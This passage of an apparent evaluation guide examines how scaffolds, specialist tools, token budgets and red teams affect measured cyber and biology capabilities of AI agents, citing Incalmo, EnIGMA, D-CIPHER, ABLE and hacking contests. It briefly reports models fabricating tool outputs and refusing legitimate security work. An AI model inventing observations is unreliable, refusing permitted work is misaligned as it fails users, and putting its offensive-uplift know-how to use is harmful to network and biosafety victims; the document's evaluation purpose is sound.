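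METR also tried two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, a popular toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. The LangChain agent did very poorly until METR gave it the basic scaffold's methods for handling long outputs and stuck commands. The ReAct design wasn't the problem, since two years later METR's own ReAct scaffold did about as well as Claude Code when both used Opus 4.5.

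METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get from a model that has already had competent post-training, though it still expected "substantial headroom". It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training, so it may have overstated what post-training added. On the other hand, it left out many obvious techniques, and its tasks were not particularly dangerous. Dangerous tasks may leave more room for improvement, because OpenAI was less likely to have trained the model for them.

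Later results show that the small gain from scaffolds was not a general rule. Palisade's InterCode-CTF rerun came out nine months later. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62% with high. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly in February 2026, after a major upgrade of the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits. METR had started from a basic scaffold that already worked well on its tasks.

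### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

Four studies from 2026 ran the same models in several scaffolds. For the largest, *Harness-Bench* (2026), Yao, Tan and colleagues wrote 300 tasks modelled on everyday office, data and software work. Starace used GAIA, whose questions require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version of CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing scientific results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro.

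| Study | Scaffolds | Models | Gap between best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, 274 tasks without images or other media | 7 | 10 | 5 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39 for Qwen3.8-27B |
| Starace, 139 questions | 3 | 5 | Up to 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Nadgir and colleagues, 39 tasks | 4 | 3 | 8 points for Opus 4.5, 18 for Opus 4.6, 44 for GPT-5.4 |
| Vats and Golev, 50 tasks | 3 | 2 | 2 points for Qwen 3.6 Plus, 8 for MiniMax M2.5 |

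No scaffold in Harness-Bench was best for every model, and six of the seven came first for at least one of the ten models. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models got their highest average scores in OpenClaw, Goose and Claude Code, while Codex, OpenAI's own agent, came fifth or sixth with each of them. On the 26 tasks that involved images and other media, however, Codex came first with two of the three. Yao and colleagues ran each model and scaffold together only once, and many of the gaps are a point or two, so the exact order means little. Still, an evaluator who ran only Codex would have had no good reason to call it the best available scaffold.

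A scaffold's effect on scores depends on the model. On the corrected CORE-Bench tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92% in Claude Code. Opus 4.5, which had scored 42% in CORE-Agent on the old CORE-Bench, now scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) also found that the contrast between two scaffolds changes with the model. With GPT-5.4, Codex and OpenCode differed strongly in which files they worked on.

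A larger or smaller design didn't reliably help either. Nanobot, which its makers describe as ultra-lightweight, came last with six of the ten models in Harness-Bench, and it also used the most tokens. In Vats and Golev's test, OpenHands, which has subagents and checking steps, did no better than OpenCode, which has a plainer loop.

Some of the largest gaps came from faults that an evaluator could fix. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose. Yao and colleagues read 261 of its runs in each scaffold and found that in Goose it had tried 69 times to call tools that didn't exist, mostly one for reading files. Models in Goose are meant to read text files through the command line, as the other models did. Adding a file-reading tool, or a sentence about the command line, might have narrowed the gap.

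Compaction caused another fault in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot. The scaffold replaced the result of a command with a notice about compaction before the result reached the model. An evaluator should therefore check both whether compaction is on and what it removes.

Starace's 28-point gap needs more caution. Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in a ReAct scaffold and 84% in one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. A third scaffold, which planned first and then acted, had the same tools as the three-role one and helped Opus about as much, so the tools may explain much of the gap. The figure also leaves out runs that a fault in Anthropic's web tool spoiled. If those count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

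As on CyberGym, a model could succeed on different tasks in scaffolds where its scores were similar. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved each task in at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4, though this is partly because using several scaffolds gave them more tries. GPT-5.4 failed nearly half the tasks in CORE-Agent, and counting any of those failures as inability would have been wrong.

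### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

If better models needed less help from the scaffold, evaluators could worry less about under-elicitation as models improved. Harness-Bench gives this some support. Models with higher average scores had scores that varied less across scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76).

These averages include partial credit, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the ten models, and its average varied little between scaffolds, but the share of tasks it completed in full ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. For GLM-5.3, that share ranged from 22% to 36%. An attack usually fails if one essential step is missing, so full completion is the more relevant measure for an inability claim.

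Starace predicted before the study that stronger models would show smaller gaps. With the spoiled runs left out, Anthropic's models fit this prediction on the easier questions. The gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5, another strong model, had a gap of only 6 points on those questions. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs, and the gaps might be different with it on.

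A plausible explanation is that a strong model can solve easy tasks in almost any scaffold, while its success on tasks near the limit of its ability still depends on the scaffold. If so, the average gap on a benchmark can shrink without making claims of inability more reliable, because those claims concern the tasks the model fails.

### Finding the best agent for a model and a domain

A scaffold's popularity is a poor guide to its performance. Rombaut uses GitHub stars as a rough measure of popularity, and counted 135,000 for OpenCode and 4,000 for mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode had the highest overall average in Harness-Bench, but it was the worst of three scaffolds for Opus 4.6 on the corrected CORE-Bench.

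Leaderboards are more useful, but Vats and Golev point out that they typically rank entries by model and often give little information about the scaffold. Bash Only uses one scaffold for all models, so it can't help anyone choose between scaffolds. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, writes that the maintainers rarely update the official leaderboard, but he welcomes their new run because the results didn't come from the models' developers.

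Flawed tasks can also distort a scaffold's score. When Nadgir and colleagues examined the 45 tasks in the old CORE-Bench, they found 15 with errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 that an agent could solve by a shortcut. Errors in the key can make a good scaffold look poor, while shortcuts favour scaffolds that find them. Some leaderboards also report how many tasks at least one entry has solved, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* under the name "any agent". If the evaluated model fails a task that other agents have solved, the task is at least possible, and someone should check the log before attributing the failure to inability.

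Cost can change which scaffold is best for an attacker. In Vats and Golev's test, Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, with almost the same success rate. If the same money bought an attacker 40 times as many attempts in Goose, Goose would be the stronger tool for any harm that allows repeated attempts. But the scaffolds count tokens differently, and in Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only a third more tokens than Goose and cost slightly less. An evaluator should measure the cost with the model and tasks being tested.

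The safest way to choose a scaffold is to run a small trial. The evaluator picks several scaffolds of different kinds, including any that do well in the relevant domain, and runs the model in each on a set of development tasks. After reading the failures and fixing obvious faults, the evaluator repeats the trial and uses the best one or two scaffolds in the final test. At Harness-Bench's average cost of 25 cents per task, running 50 tasks in each of seven scaffolds would cost less than $100, though hacking tasks with large budgets would cost much more.

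Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and scored it on the rest. Compared with one shared scaffold, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged. The benefit is usually modest, so the main reason to try several scaffolds is that it can reveal a mismatch as bad as Qwen's in Goose.

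### Competitions

An evaluator can only try the scaffolds it knows about, but a competition invites other people to bring theirs. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two hacking contests that Palisade Research opened to AI agents alongside human teams in March 2025. They propose "elicitation bounties", prizes for getting the best performance out of AI, as a supplement to testing by a single organisation.

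The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Agents could work on all of them locally. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent, based on the one from its InterCode-CTF rerun, would solve about half.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
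| Claude Code, entered by Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade's own agent | 14 | 2 |
| Aider, entered by Palisade | – | 3 |

Palisade had underestimated even its own agent, and most of the other entries beat that agent. Palisade was unusually good at elicitation, so its underestimate is a strong argument for asking outsiders. But the contest did not require every entrant to use the same model, so the differences in results don't measure the scaffolds alone.

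The leading entries took very different amounts of work. CAI's team spent about 500 hours building its scaffold. The person behind Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, mostly on prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags and made it inspect the task first. Palisade's second-placed entry was Claude Code with a prompt for hacking contests. All three solved 19 challenges, so the contest was too easy to show whether the extra work made CAI more capable. CAI did finish first among the AI teams, and *CAI* (2025), the paper describing the agent, reports that it was active for only three of the 48 hours.

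Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was harder, and the agents' scores differed widely. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges and ranked in the top 10% of the 8,129 registered teams. Claude Code solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not set up its entries to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If CAI hadn't entered, the best AI score would have been 8% instead of 32%, largely because of that missing setup.

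A scaffold that wins a contest may not stay the best for long, or be the best for every model. CAI came last of five scaffolds in its makers' own 2026 test on Cybench, though under tighter limits.

Contests also miss many of the people whose scaffolds matter most. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although the team behind CAI contacted Palisade unprompted. Only two AI teams entered Cyber Apocalypse. Criminal groups and states have even less reason to show what they have built. A weak contest result may therefore only mean that the best builders did not enter, though a strong one can still refute an inability claim.

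By 2026, using AI agents was normal at some contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) is a participant's account of that year's contest at BSides San Francisco, a security conference. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas only one team had come close to a full score a year earlier. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. The participant solved almost every challenge with Claude Code on a $100 monthly plan, using a one-line prompt and occasional guidance.

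The winning team then published its agent, which runs several models on the same challenge in parallel. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, quickly finishes the easy challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 takes longer and reasons more deeply. Another model coordinates them and shares their discoveries. If one agent seems stuck, the coordinator sends it a new prompt with anything useful the others have found.

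So many teams had full scores that speed decided the winner. The result shows that the combination was fast, but not that it could solve challenges a single model couldn't. Include Security wrote at the time that AI still couldn't solve most challenges without help at harder contests such as DEF CON. Those contests would be a better test of whether combining models adds ability.

A scaffold with several models also makes an inability claim harder to word. Suppose a new model fails a task alone but succeeds when the coordinator passes it a hint from a competitor's model. The new model still can't do the task by itself, but an attacker can use both models. If the claim is about what an attacker could achieve with the new model's help, the evaluator should include public scaffolds that combine models, and also test those scaffolds without the new model to see how much it contributes.

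## Specialist tools for cyber and science tests

An agent with a command line can run most of the software that hackers and biologists use, and many tests therefore offer little else. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs Cybench with only a Bash command line, Python and a way to submit answers. Meta also gave the models only Bash and Python for the hacking tests in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, and it concedes that this "may underestimate capabilities".

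A command line is not enough for an agent to use interactive programs. A debugger, for example, pauses a running program and waits for the user's next instruction, but a basic scaffold runs one command, returns the output and moves on. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 1.5 Flash opened an interactive reverse-engineering tool, then typed the tool's commands into the ordinary command line, which could not interpret them.

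Other programs are hard to call correctly. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of security tool use, found that the main bottleneck for open-weight models was getting a command's arguments right (the settings and targets that follow its name). A tool with fewer settings can remove that difficulty.

Scientific work often depends on tools that supply data or calculations a language model can't, such as a protein database or software that predicts how a protein folds. Failing a test without these tools shows only that the model can't do the task unaided, and a serious user wouldn't work without them.

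### Interactive tools in EnIGMA

*EnIGMA* presents a hacking agent with tools that let a model operate a debugger and a program for connecting to servers. Its developers tested the agent on 390 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from four benchmarks. The agent achieved the best results at the time on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, and its developers concluded that the new tools and interfaces helped substantially.

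Udeshi and colleagues later compared EnIGMA's published scores with those of their own agent D-CIPHER and a plain baseline agent, which they reran. The HackTheBox benchmark in their comparison is a set of 50 tasks from a hacking practice site.

| Model and benchmark | Baseline | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NYU CTF Bench | 13.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cybench | 15.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
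| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HackTheBox | 38.0% | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, NYU CTF Bench | 6.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o, Cybench | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, HackTheBox | 16.0% | 16.3% | 16.0% |

EnIGMA's advantage over the baseline is small or absent in most rows, and on HackTheBox the baseline did much better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this doesn't show that interactive tools are useless, because a newer version of a model without the tools may have caught up with an older version that had them. Udeshi and colleagues reran the baseline to see how much recent model updates had helped, whereas EnIGMA's scores come from its original paper.

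Individual runs show more clearly what the tools do. On one cryptography task, GPT-4o succeeded in EnIGMA and failed in D-CIPHER. EnIGMA's tools for reading and editing long files let the model concentrate on writing and refining one script. In D-CIPHER, it kept printing large files in full, which filled its context. On a reverse-engineering task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in D-CIPHER, where the planner had it analyse the program step by step. It failed in EnIGMA because it mostly guessed at the answer instead of making proper use of the debugger it had.

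*EnIGMA* also identified a behavior it calls "soliloquizing", in which the model makes up an observation without interacting with the environment, for instance by writing a command and then inventing its output. This can make a test understate the model's ability, because the model may fail by working from invented facts. It can also make a test overstate that ability, because the model may produce a correct flag that it remembers from training without having attacked anything. An evaluator can catch both by comparing the outputs the model refers to with the scaffold's record of the commands it ran.

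### Planners and tuned settings

D-CIPHER has few specialist tools. It gives the model direct access to one reverse-engineering program because that program has no convenient command-line interface. Its prompts only mention other security software. Most of its design concerns the division of work. An "auto-prompter" examines the challenge and writes the opening instructions. A planner then assigns tasks to executors, each of which starts with an empty history and returns a short summary.

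Udeshi and colleagues tested the system on NYU CTF Bench with one part removed at a time to see which parts mattered. Without the planner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 19.0% to 14.0% and GPT-4o's from 10.5% to 9.0%. Without the auto-prompter, GPT-4o's score fell by one percentage point, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by three, mostly on tasks that involve exploiting a program. In one of these tasks, the auto-prompter had followed a misleading clue and directed the other agents to the wrong variables.

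The advantage over EnIGMA may not be general either. Lee and colleagues found that EnIGMA did better on much the same tasks, with every model they tried.

D-CIPHER's failures are also weak evidence of inability, because each run had a budget of only $3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs most often ended because they ran out of money, while the other models more often gave up.

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, tested how D-CIPHER's settings affect its results. They gave seven models one attempt at each of 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% and Llama 4 Maverick 8%. The researchers then varied the temperature (how random the model's word choices are), a related setting called top-p, and the maximum length in tokens.

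The length limit had the clearest effect. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens but only 10 with a limit of 8,192, so an evaluator who raised the limit to help the model would have lowered its score.

Shao and colleagues also recommend high temperature and top-p for strong models, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks, 38, at the default value of each of the three settings. These three results probably come from the same run, so luck in that run could explain all three peaks. At most other values of top-p, the model solved 32 to 34 tasks.

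### Incalmo and simulated networks

Specialist tools made a much larger difference on whole networks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, where an attacker has to pass through several machines to reach valuable data or take control of a key computer. They first tested existing agents, including a plain command-line agent whose prompt they wrote with an expert at a leading AI company.

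These agents mostly failed, and the plain agent's logs show some likely reasons. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of that agent's actions had nothing to do with a successful attack. It also got many relevant commands wrong, and one early mistake could block the rest of an attack. The output of old commands also filled its context.

Incalmo lets the model choose among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining more privileges on a machine, and copying data out. Ordinary software with no language model then carries out the chosen task. Other services keep a record of the network and provide possible routes through it, which the model can look up as needed.

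Singer and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each network, with and without Incalmo. They counted a network as a success if the agent reached at least one valuable target in at least one run. They used smaller sets of networks to test changes to the design.

| Setup | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command-line agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 networks |
| Incalmo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
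| Incalmo with 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks | Ten models | 0 of 10 with any model |
| Incalmo without the model's access to the record and routes | Several models | 1 to 5 fewer of 10 than with access |
| Incalmo with language-model agents carrying out all five tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

The model was the same, and the difference between 3 and 37 is far too large to be luck. In the version with 19 low-level actions, those actions mirrored the ones Incalmo's own software uses, and the models could still consult the record of the network, yet none succeeded anywhere. The models lacked a reliable way to combine the actions.

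The comparison has limits. Singer and colleagues didn't test a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which would have handled a long context better than the plain agent did. The test networks had only known vulnerabilities, and nobody was defending them. Anthropic, which developed Incalmo with Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks.

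Even so, before Incalmo, an evaluator could have tried several published hacking agents with leading models, seen them fail on nearly every network, and sincerely but wrongly claimed that the models lacked the ability.

### Tools for biology

Biology benchmarks give more mixed results. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 1,900 tasks in areas such as finding facts in papers, querying databases, correcting laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences. They ran leading models with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution, and found that the benefit from tools varied.

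How much specialist tools help should depend on what the question requires. Database questions were among the hardest in the original LAB-Bench because models at the time had little access to search tools, so low scores on them reflected that limited access more than poor understanding.

The most detailed test of how well agents use biological design tools is Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues' *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026). The team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divided the computer work of redesigning a viral protein into eight steps and added a separate planning task. One step required the agent to use ProteinMPNN, a specialised AI model that proposes protein sequences, and another required it to interpret the output of AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The team gave the agents the correct answers to any earlier steps they needed, and ran each model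 ten times per step.

Seven of the 15 models refused every task, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so ABLE doesn't show what those models can do. Among the rest, Gemini 3 Pro was the only one to complete every step at least once. It never failed on four of the steps, and on the other four it succeeded in 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of runs. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 2.7% of getting all eight right in one try:

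0.3² × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

The low figure comes mainly from two steps that need biological judgement: choosing which parts of the protein to preserve and deciding on a design strategy. The model always chose a suitable tool.

Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts. On the ProteinMPNN step, experts with practical experience of such tools averaged 0.94 out of 1, those without it averaged 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.86. Operating the tool therefore takes skill, even though ProteinMPNN does the calculation. ABLE doesn't test models without the tools, so it measures how well models use the tools but not how much the tools help.

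The way a scaffold presents a tool sometimes matters too. The review *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that general agents did worse than a system with ready-made tools for AlphaGenome, an AI model of DNA. *Morpheus.AI* (2026) found no such effect when agents used a simulator called Morpheus to rebuild models of living tissue from 15 published studies. The researchers connected the simulator in different ways, and the setups that could run it had statistically indistinguishable scores.

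### When the tool does the hard step

In Incalmo, the model decides where to go next, and the toolkit finds the weakness and breaks in. A successful attack therefore doesn't clearly show that the model has any hacking ability, though whether this matters depends on the claim being made.

For a claim about what a malicious user could do, it matters little whether the model or the toolkit did the difficult part, because the harm to the victim is the same. Incalmo's code is public, so an evaluator has to consider the model and Incalmo together before claiming that a criminal group couldn't use the model to break into networks. In biology, *BixBench3* (2026) mentions two assistants, Biomni and Claude Science, that already bundle biomedical tools and databases, so someone without the skill to assemble such a collection can use one of them.

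To measure what a model adds, the evaluator has to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools. Let *p*(*M*, *T*) be the share of tasks that model *M* solves with tools *T*, and let *T*₀ be a plain command line. The tools add *p*(*M*, *T*) − *p*(*M*, *T*₀). Replacing an older model *N* with *M* adds *p*(*M*, *T*) − *p*(*N*, *T*).

Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 34 more of the 40 networks with Incalmo than without it, a gain of 85 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much less. Singer and colleagues tried ten models with Incalmo on a set of ten networks, and each succeeded on between six and nine. Small models with Incalmo did better than large ones without it. A language model did seem necessary, since a well-known attack program without one made little progress, but that program was not Incalmo with the model removed.

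An evaluator comparing models must give each one the same tools, but the wrong tools can hide a real difference. Meta warns in its report that high-quality tools "may mask differences in model performance". Incalmo, for example, brought a small model close to a large one. A plain command line would also have hidden the difference on these networks, because almost every model failed with it. The evaluator needs tools that don't put every score near zero or every score near the maximum.

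| Claim | Tools to use in the test |
|---|---|
| An actor can't cause the harm with this model. | Everything the actor could get and operate |
| The model adds little to what the actor can already do. | The best tools available to the actor, with the new model and with existing ones |
| One model is more capable than another. | The same tools for both |
| The model lacks a particular skill. | No tool that performs the skill itself |

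The last kind of claim doesn't show that a model is safe, though it can easily be read that way. A model that can't write an exploit may still be dangerous if free software can write one.

### Choosing the tools

An evaluator can start with the software that people use for the harmful task, then ask whether the actor in the claim could get it, afford it and learn to use it with the model's help. The standard doesn't require every tool that exists. A tool that contains the solution to a particular test belongs in that test only if the actor could build something similar for a real target.

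The evaluator must then decide how to provide each tool. If the model can run a program reliably from the command line, installing it and mentioning it in the prompt may be enough, as in D-CIPHER. A program that requires back-and-forth input while it runs needs an interactive tool like EnIGMA's. If the logs show the model repeatedly making mistakes in long sequences of commands, the evaluator should try a higher-level tool like Incalmo's.

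Adding tools can also make an agent perform worse. Udeshi and colleagues cite earlier findings that too many tools, or tools with wordy interfaces, overwhelm an agent. The safest course is to run some development tasks with and without each major tool and keep the ones that help.

Cai and colleagues installed the agents' tools in advance, which a real user would have to do themselves. A success in ABLE therefore overstates what a beginner could do with the model, while a failure is stronger evidence of inability because the agent failed even with that work done.

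### Whether the strongest models still need them

Models have become better at working without specialist tools. Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit agency. With a plain command line and standard security software, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the target machines and gave up. With the Incalmo toolkit, it took data from all 48 databases. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials. It recognised a known weakness and wrote the attack itself, which Incalmo had done for the older model.

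Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack but lacked technical knowledge and gave up too easily. If so, Incalmo mostly compensated for weaknesses that later training has partly fixed.

Results on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, also suggest that general agents can be enough. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) ran several open-weight models on it in Claude Code, a coding agent not built for hacking. Kimi K3 succeeded on 82.9% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 on 80.6%. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for security work raised its score from 9.75% to 51.29%, which means that many of its earlier failures came from a lack of skill that training could supply.

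However, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress on five of Anthropic's nine simulated networks without the Incalmo toolkit. Stronger models have come out since and may need less help, but only a new test without the toolkit would show how much less.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested six leading models on finding known flaws in web applications and other software. They found 4–8% of the flaws on their own and 10–19% with outside security tools. The paper attributes the low scores to models that can call the tools but can't use them systematically, and it argues for models specialised in security. Refusals may also have lowered the scores, since GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. A scaffold with instructions on how to proceed might have raised the scores.

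These findings are consistent if tools help for different reasons. A tool that makes up for missing knowledge or clumsy commands should become less useful as models improve. But even a capable model needs a simulator to run a simulation, and it can't read a private database without access. An evaluator should therefore recheck whether tools like Incalmo help each new model, and keep providing data and specialised software wherever the actor would have them.

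Low scores in a simple setup can still support a narrow claim. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten hacking challenges with a terminal and web search. The best model completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average, and the paper concludes that current agents "remain limited". But it used only one scaffold and excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. The result therefore applies to fairly cheap models in that scaffold and doesn't show what an attacker with a larger budget or better tools could do.

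### Missing and broken tools

A missing tool can produce failures that look like inability. Palisade's log reading and Project Naptime's debugger addressed this problem. In one D-CIPHER run, the model wrote a script to control a debugger, but the system lacked some supporting software. The model spent several turns trying to fix the errors and then failed the task. Meta's report lists "insufficient use of debugging tools" among the reasons its models did badly at exploiting programs. An interactive debugger like EnIGMA's might have helped, but Meta didn't test one.

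A tool can also work only some of the time. Anthropic describes a simulation from summer 2025 in which a purpose-built tool for getting past a security feature sometimes failed. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed and used another known method. A weaker model might have stopped there, and an evaluator who looked only at the final score would have blamed the model.

Sometimes the task itself is faulty. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, it left out three of the 40 tasks because of "implementation difficulties". If it had counted them as failures, an agent that solved all the others would have scored 92.5%.

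Broken infrastructure is rarely the main cause of failure in a mature scaffold. Shao and colleagues had a language model sort D-CIPHER's failures into 21 types. Gaps in knowledge were the most common, and infrastructure faults were among the least common. But this method probably misses some cases where a tool was never installed. Unlike a crash, a missing tool may leave no error in the log, and the model's clumsy attempt to work without it can look like a gap in knowledge.

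In ABLE, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before calling any tool or carrying out their plans. On the ProteinMPNN step, Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 over all its runs and 0.96 when Cai and colleagues excluded those that stopped early. For DeepSeek V3.2, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.97. If the stopped runs scored zero, these averages imply that about five of Kimi K2's ten runs continued and about three of DeepSeek's. The samples are small, but both models could clearly use the tool. A scaffold that prompted them to continue might have recovered many of the stopped runs.

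The same correction did much less for Kimi K2 on the task of choosing the best designs from AlphaFold3's output, where its average rose only from 0.03 to 0.17. On the design strategy task, both models scored zero with or without the stopped runs. Early stopping can't explain those failures, so they are better evidence of a real weakness. They could still have another cause in the setup, because every model in ABLE except Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro sometimes made up a tool's output instead of calling the tool.

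## The strongest plausible attacker as the standard

To test a model against "the strongest plausible attacker", an evaluator needs a description of that attacker specific enough to replicate. A useful description covers at least six attributes, each of which determines part of the test.

| Attribute | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Skill | Who writes the prompts and adapts the scaffold |
| Staff and time | How many hours of work go into the scaffold, and how long the agent may run |
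| Money | How many tokens and attempts the agent gets |
| Access to the model | Whether the attacker can fine-tune the weights or only send requests |
| Published methods | Which public scaffolds, tools and papers the evaluator must try, up to a stated date |
| Starting position | Whether the agent starts outside the network or already has some access |

Evaluators can easily overlook the attacker's starting position. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made in a target system. An evaluator who always starts the agent outside an untouched network would not be testing for an attacker who arrives after someone else has broken in.

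The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a ready-made profile of non-state attackers: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. But the profile was written for security, not elicitation. It specifies which thieves a developer must stop from taking model weights. Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, gives no figures for attackers.

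The profile is still specific enough to reuse. Ten people working full-time for three months put in about 4,800 hours, nearly ten times what CAI's team spent on its scaffold for Palisade's hacking contests. One engineer working on a scaffold for a week would fall far short of that. But the profile doesn't specify whether the ten people know anything about AI agents or can get the model's weights. They also have the wrong skills for a claim about biological weapons.

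OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with more computing power when they tested gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a technical expert who could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing alone. These are some of the attackers that evaluators and officials have described:

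| Attacker | Skill and staff | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Goemans and colleagues' data analyst | One person with little or no knowledge of security | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Wei and colleagues' attacker | No outside knowledge or stronger model | Eight hours on one H100 chip, under $36 |
| The EU Code's non-state attackers | About ten experienced professionals | Up to €1 million and several months |
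| Wallace and colleagues' attacker | Expert in machine learning, with good training software | At least $1 million of computing |
| Goemans and colleagues' best-funded states | Able to build specialised scaffolds | $10 million to $1 billion per operation |

Money is the easiest attribute to compare, but the richer attacker isn't always stronger. The machine-learning expert could outspend the ten professionals on computing and still know less about breaking into a network.

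### A red team that stands in for the attacker

Redwood Research's method replaces the real adversary with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. The team adapts scaffolds, writes prompts or fine-tunes the model, as a malicious user would. Redwood Research calls this human-bounding elicitation because the team's best result is meant to be an upper bound on what the real attackers could get.

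The team needs enough time to search for a good scaffold, as well as enough skill, because the evaluator sees only the score the team reached. A skilled team with two days may not find the best scaffold it could build.

A red team of 100 contractors is easy to compare with the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, because it has more labour and more skills. Often, though, neither side has the advantage in both. Twenty machine-learning engineers might build a better scaffold than ten professional intruders but overlook an attack that any of the intruders would try. The developer then has to hire someone with the missing skill or admit that the red team's score is not an upper bound.

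The method fails when the adversary is the whole open-source community, because no company can employ more scaffold builders than the rest of the world. The community also keeps improving its scaffolds, and a red team working in March can't imitate one that somebody will publish in June.

This refutes a claim that nobody could make the model dangerous, because that claim covers the people who invent the methods, but a claim only about lone terrorists may still hold.

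Redwood Research suggests that the developer deal with change by treating the deployment as a series of short periods, assuming that nothing changes within each one, and rerunning the tests between them. A developer that has published the weights has to rely on a forecast of how much scaffolds and training methods will improve.

### Token budgets on simulated networks

An attacker who spends more on a model is mostly buying tokens, and extra tokens can help a lot. In the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that OpenAI cites, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, with no plateau.

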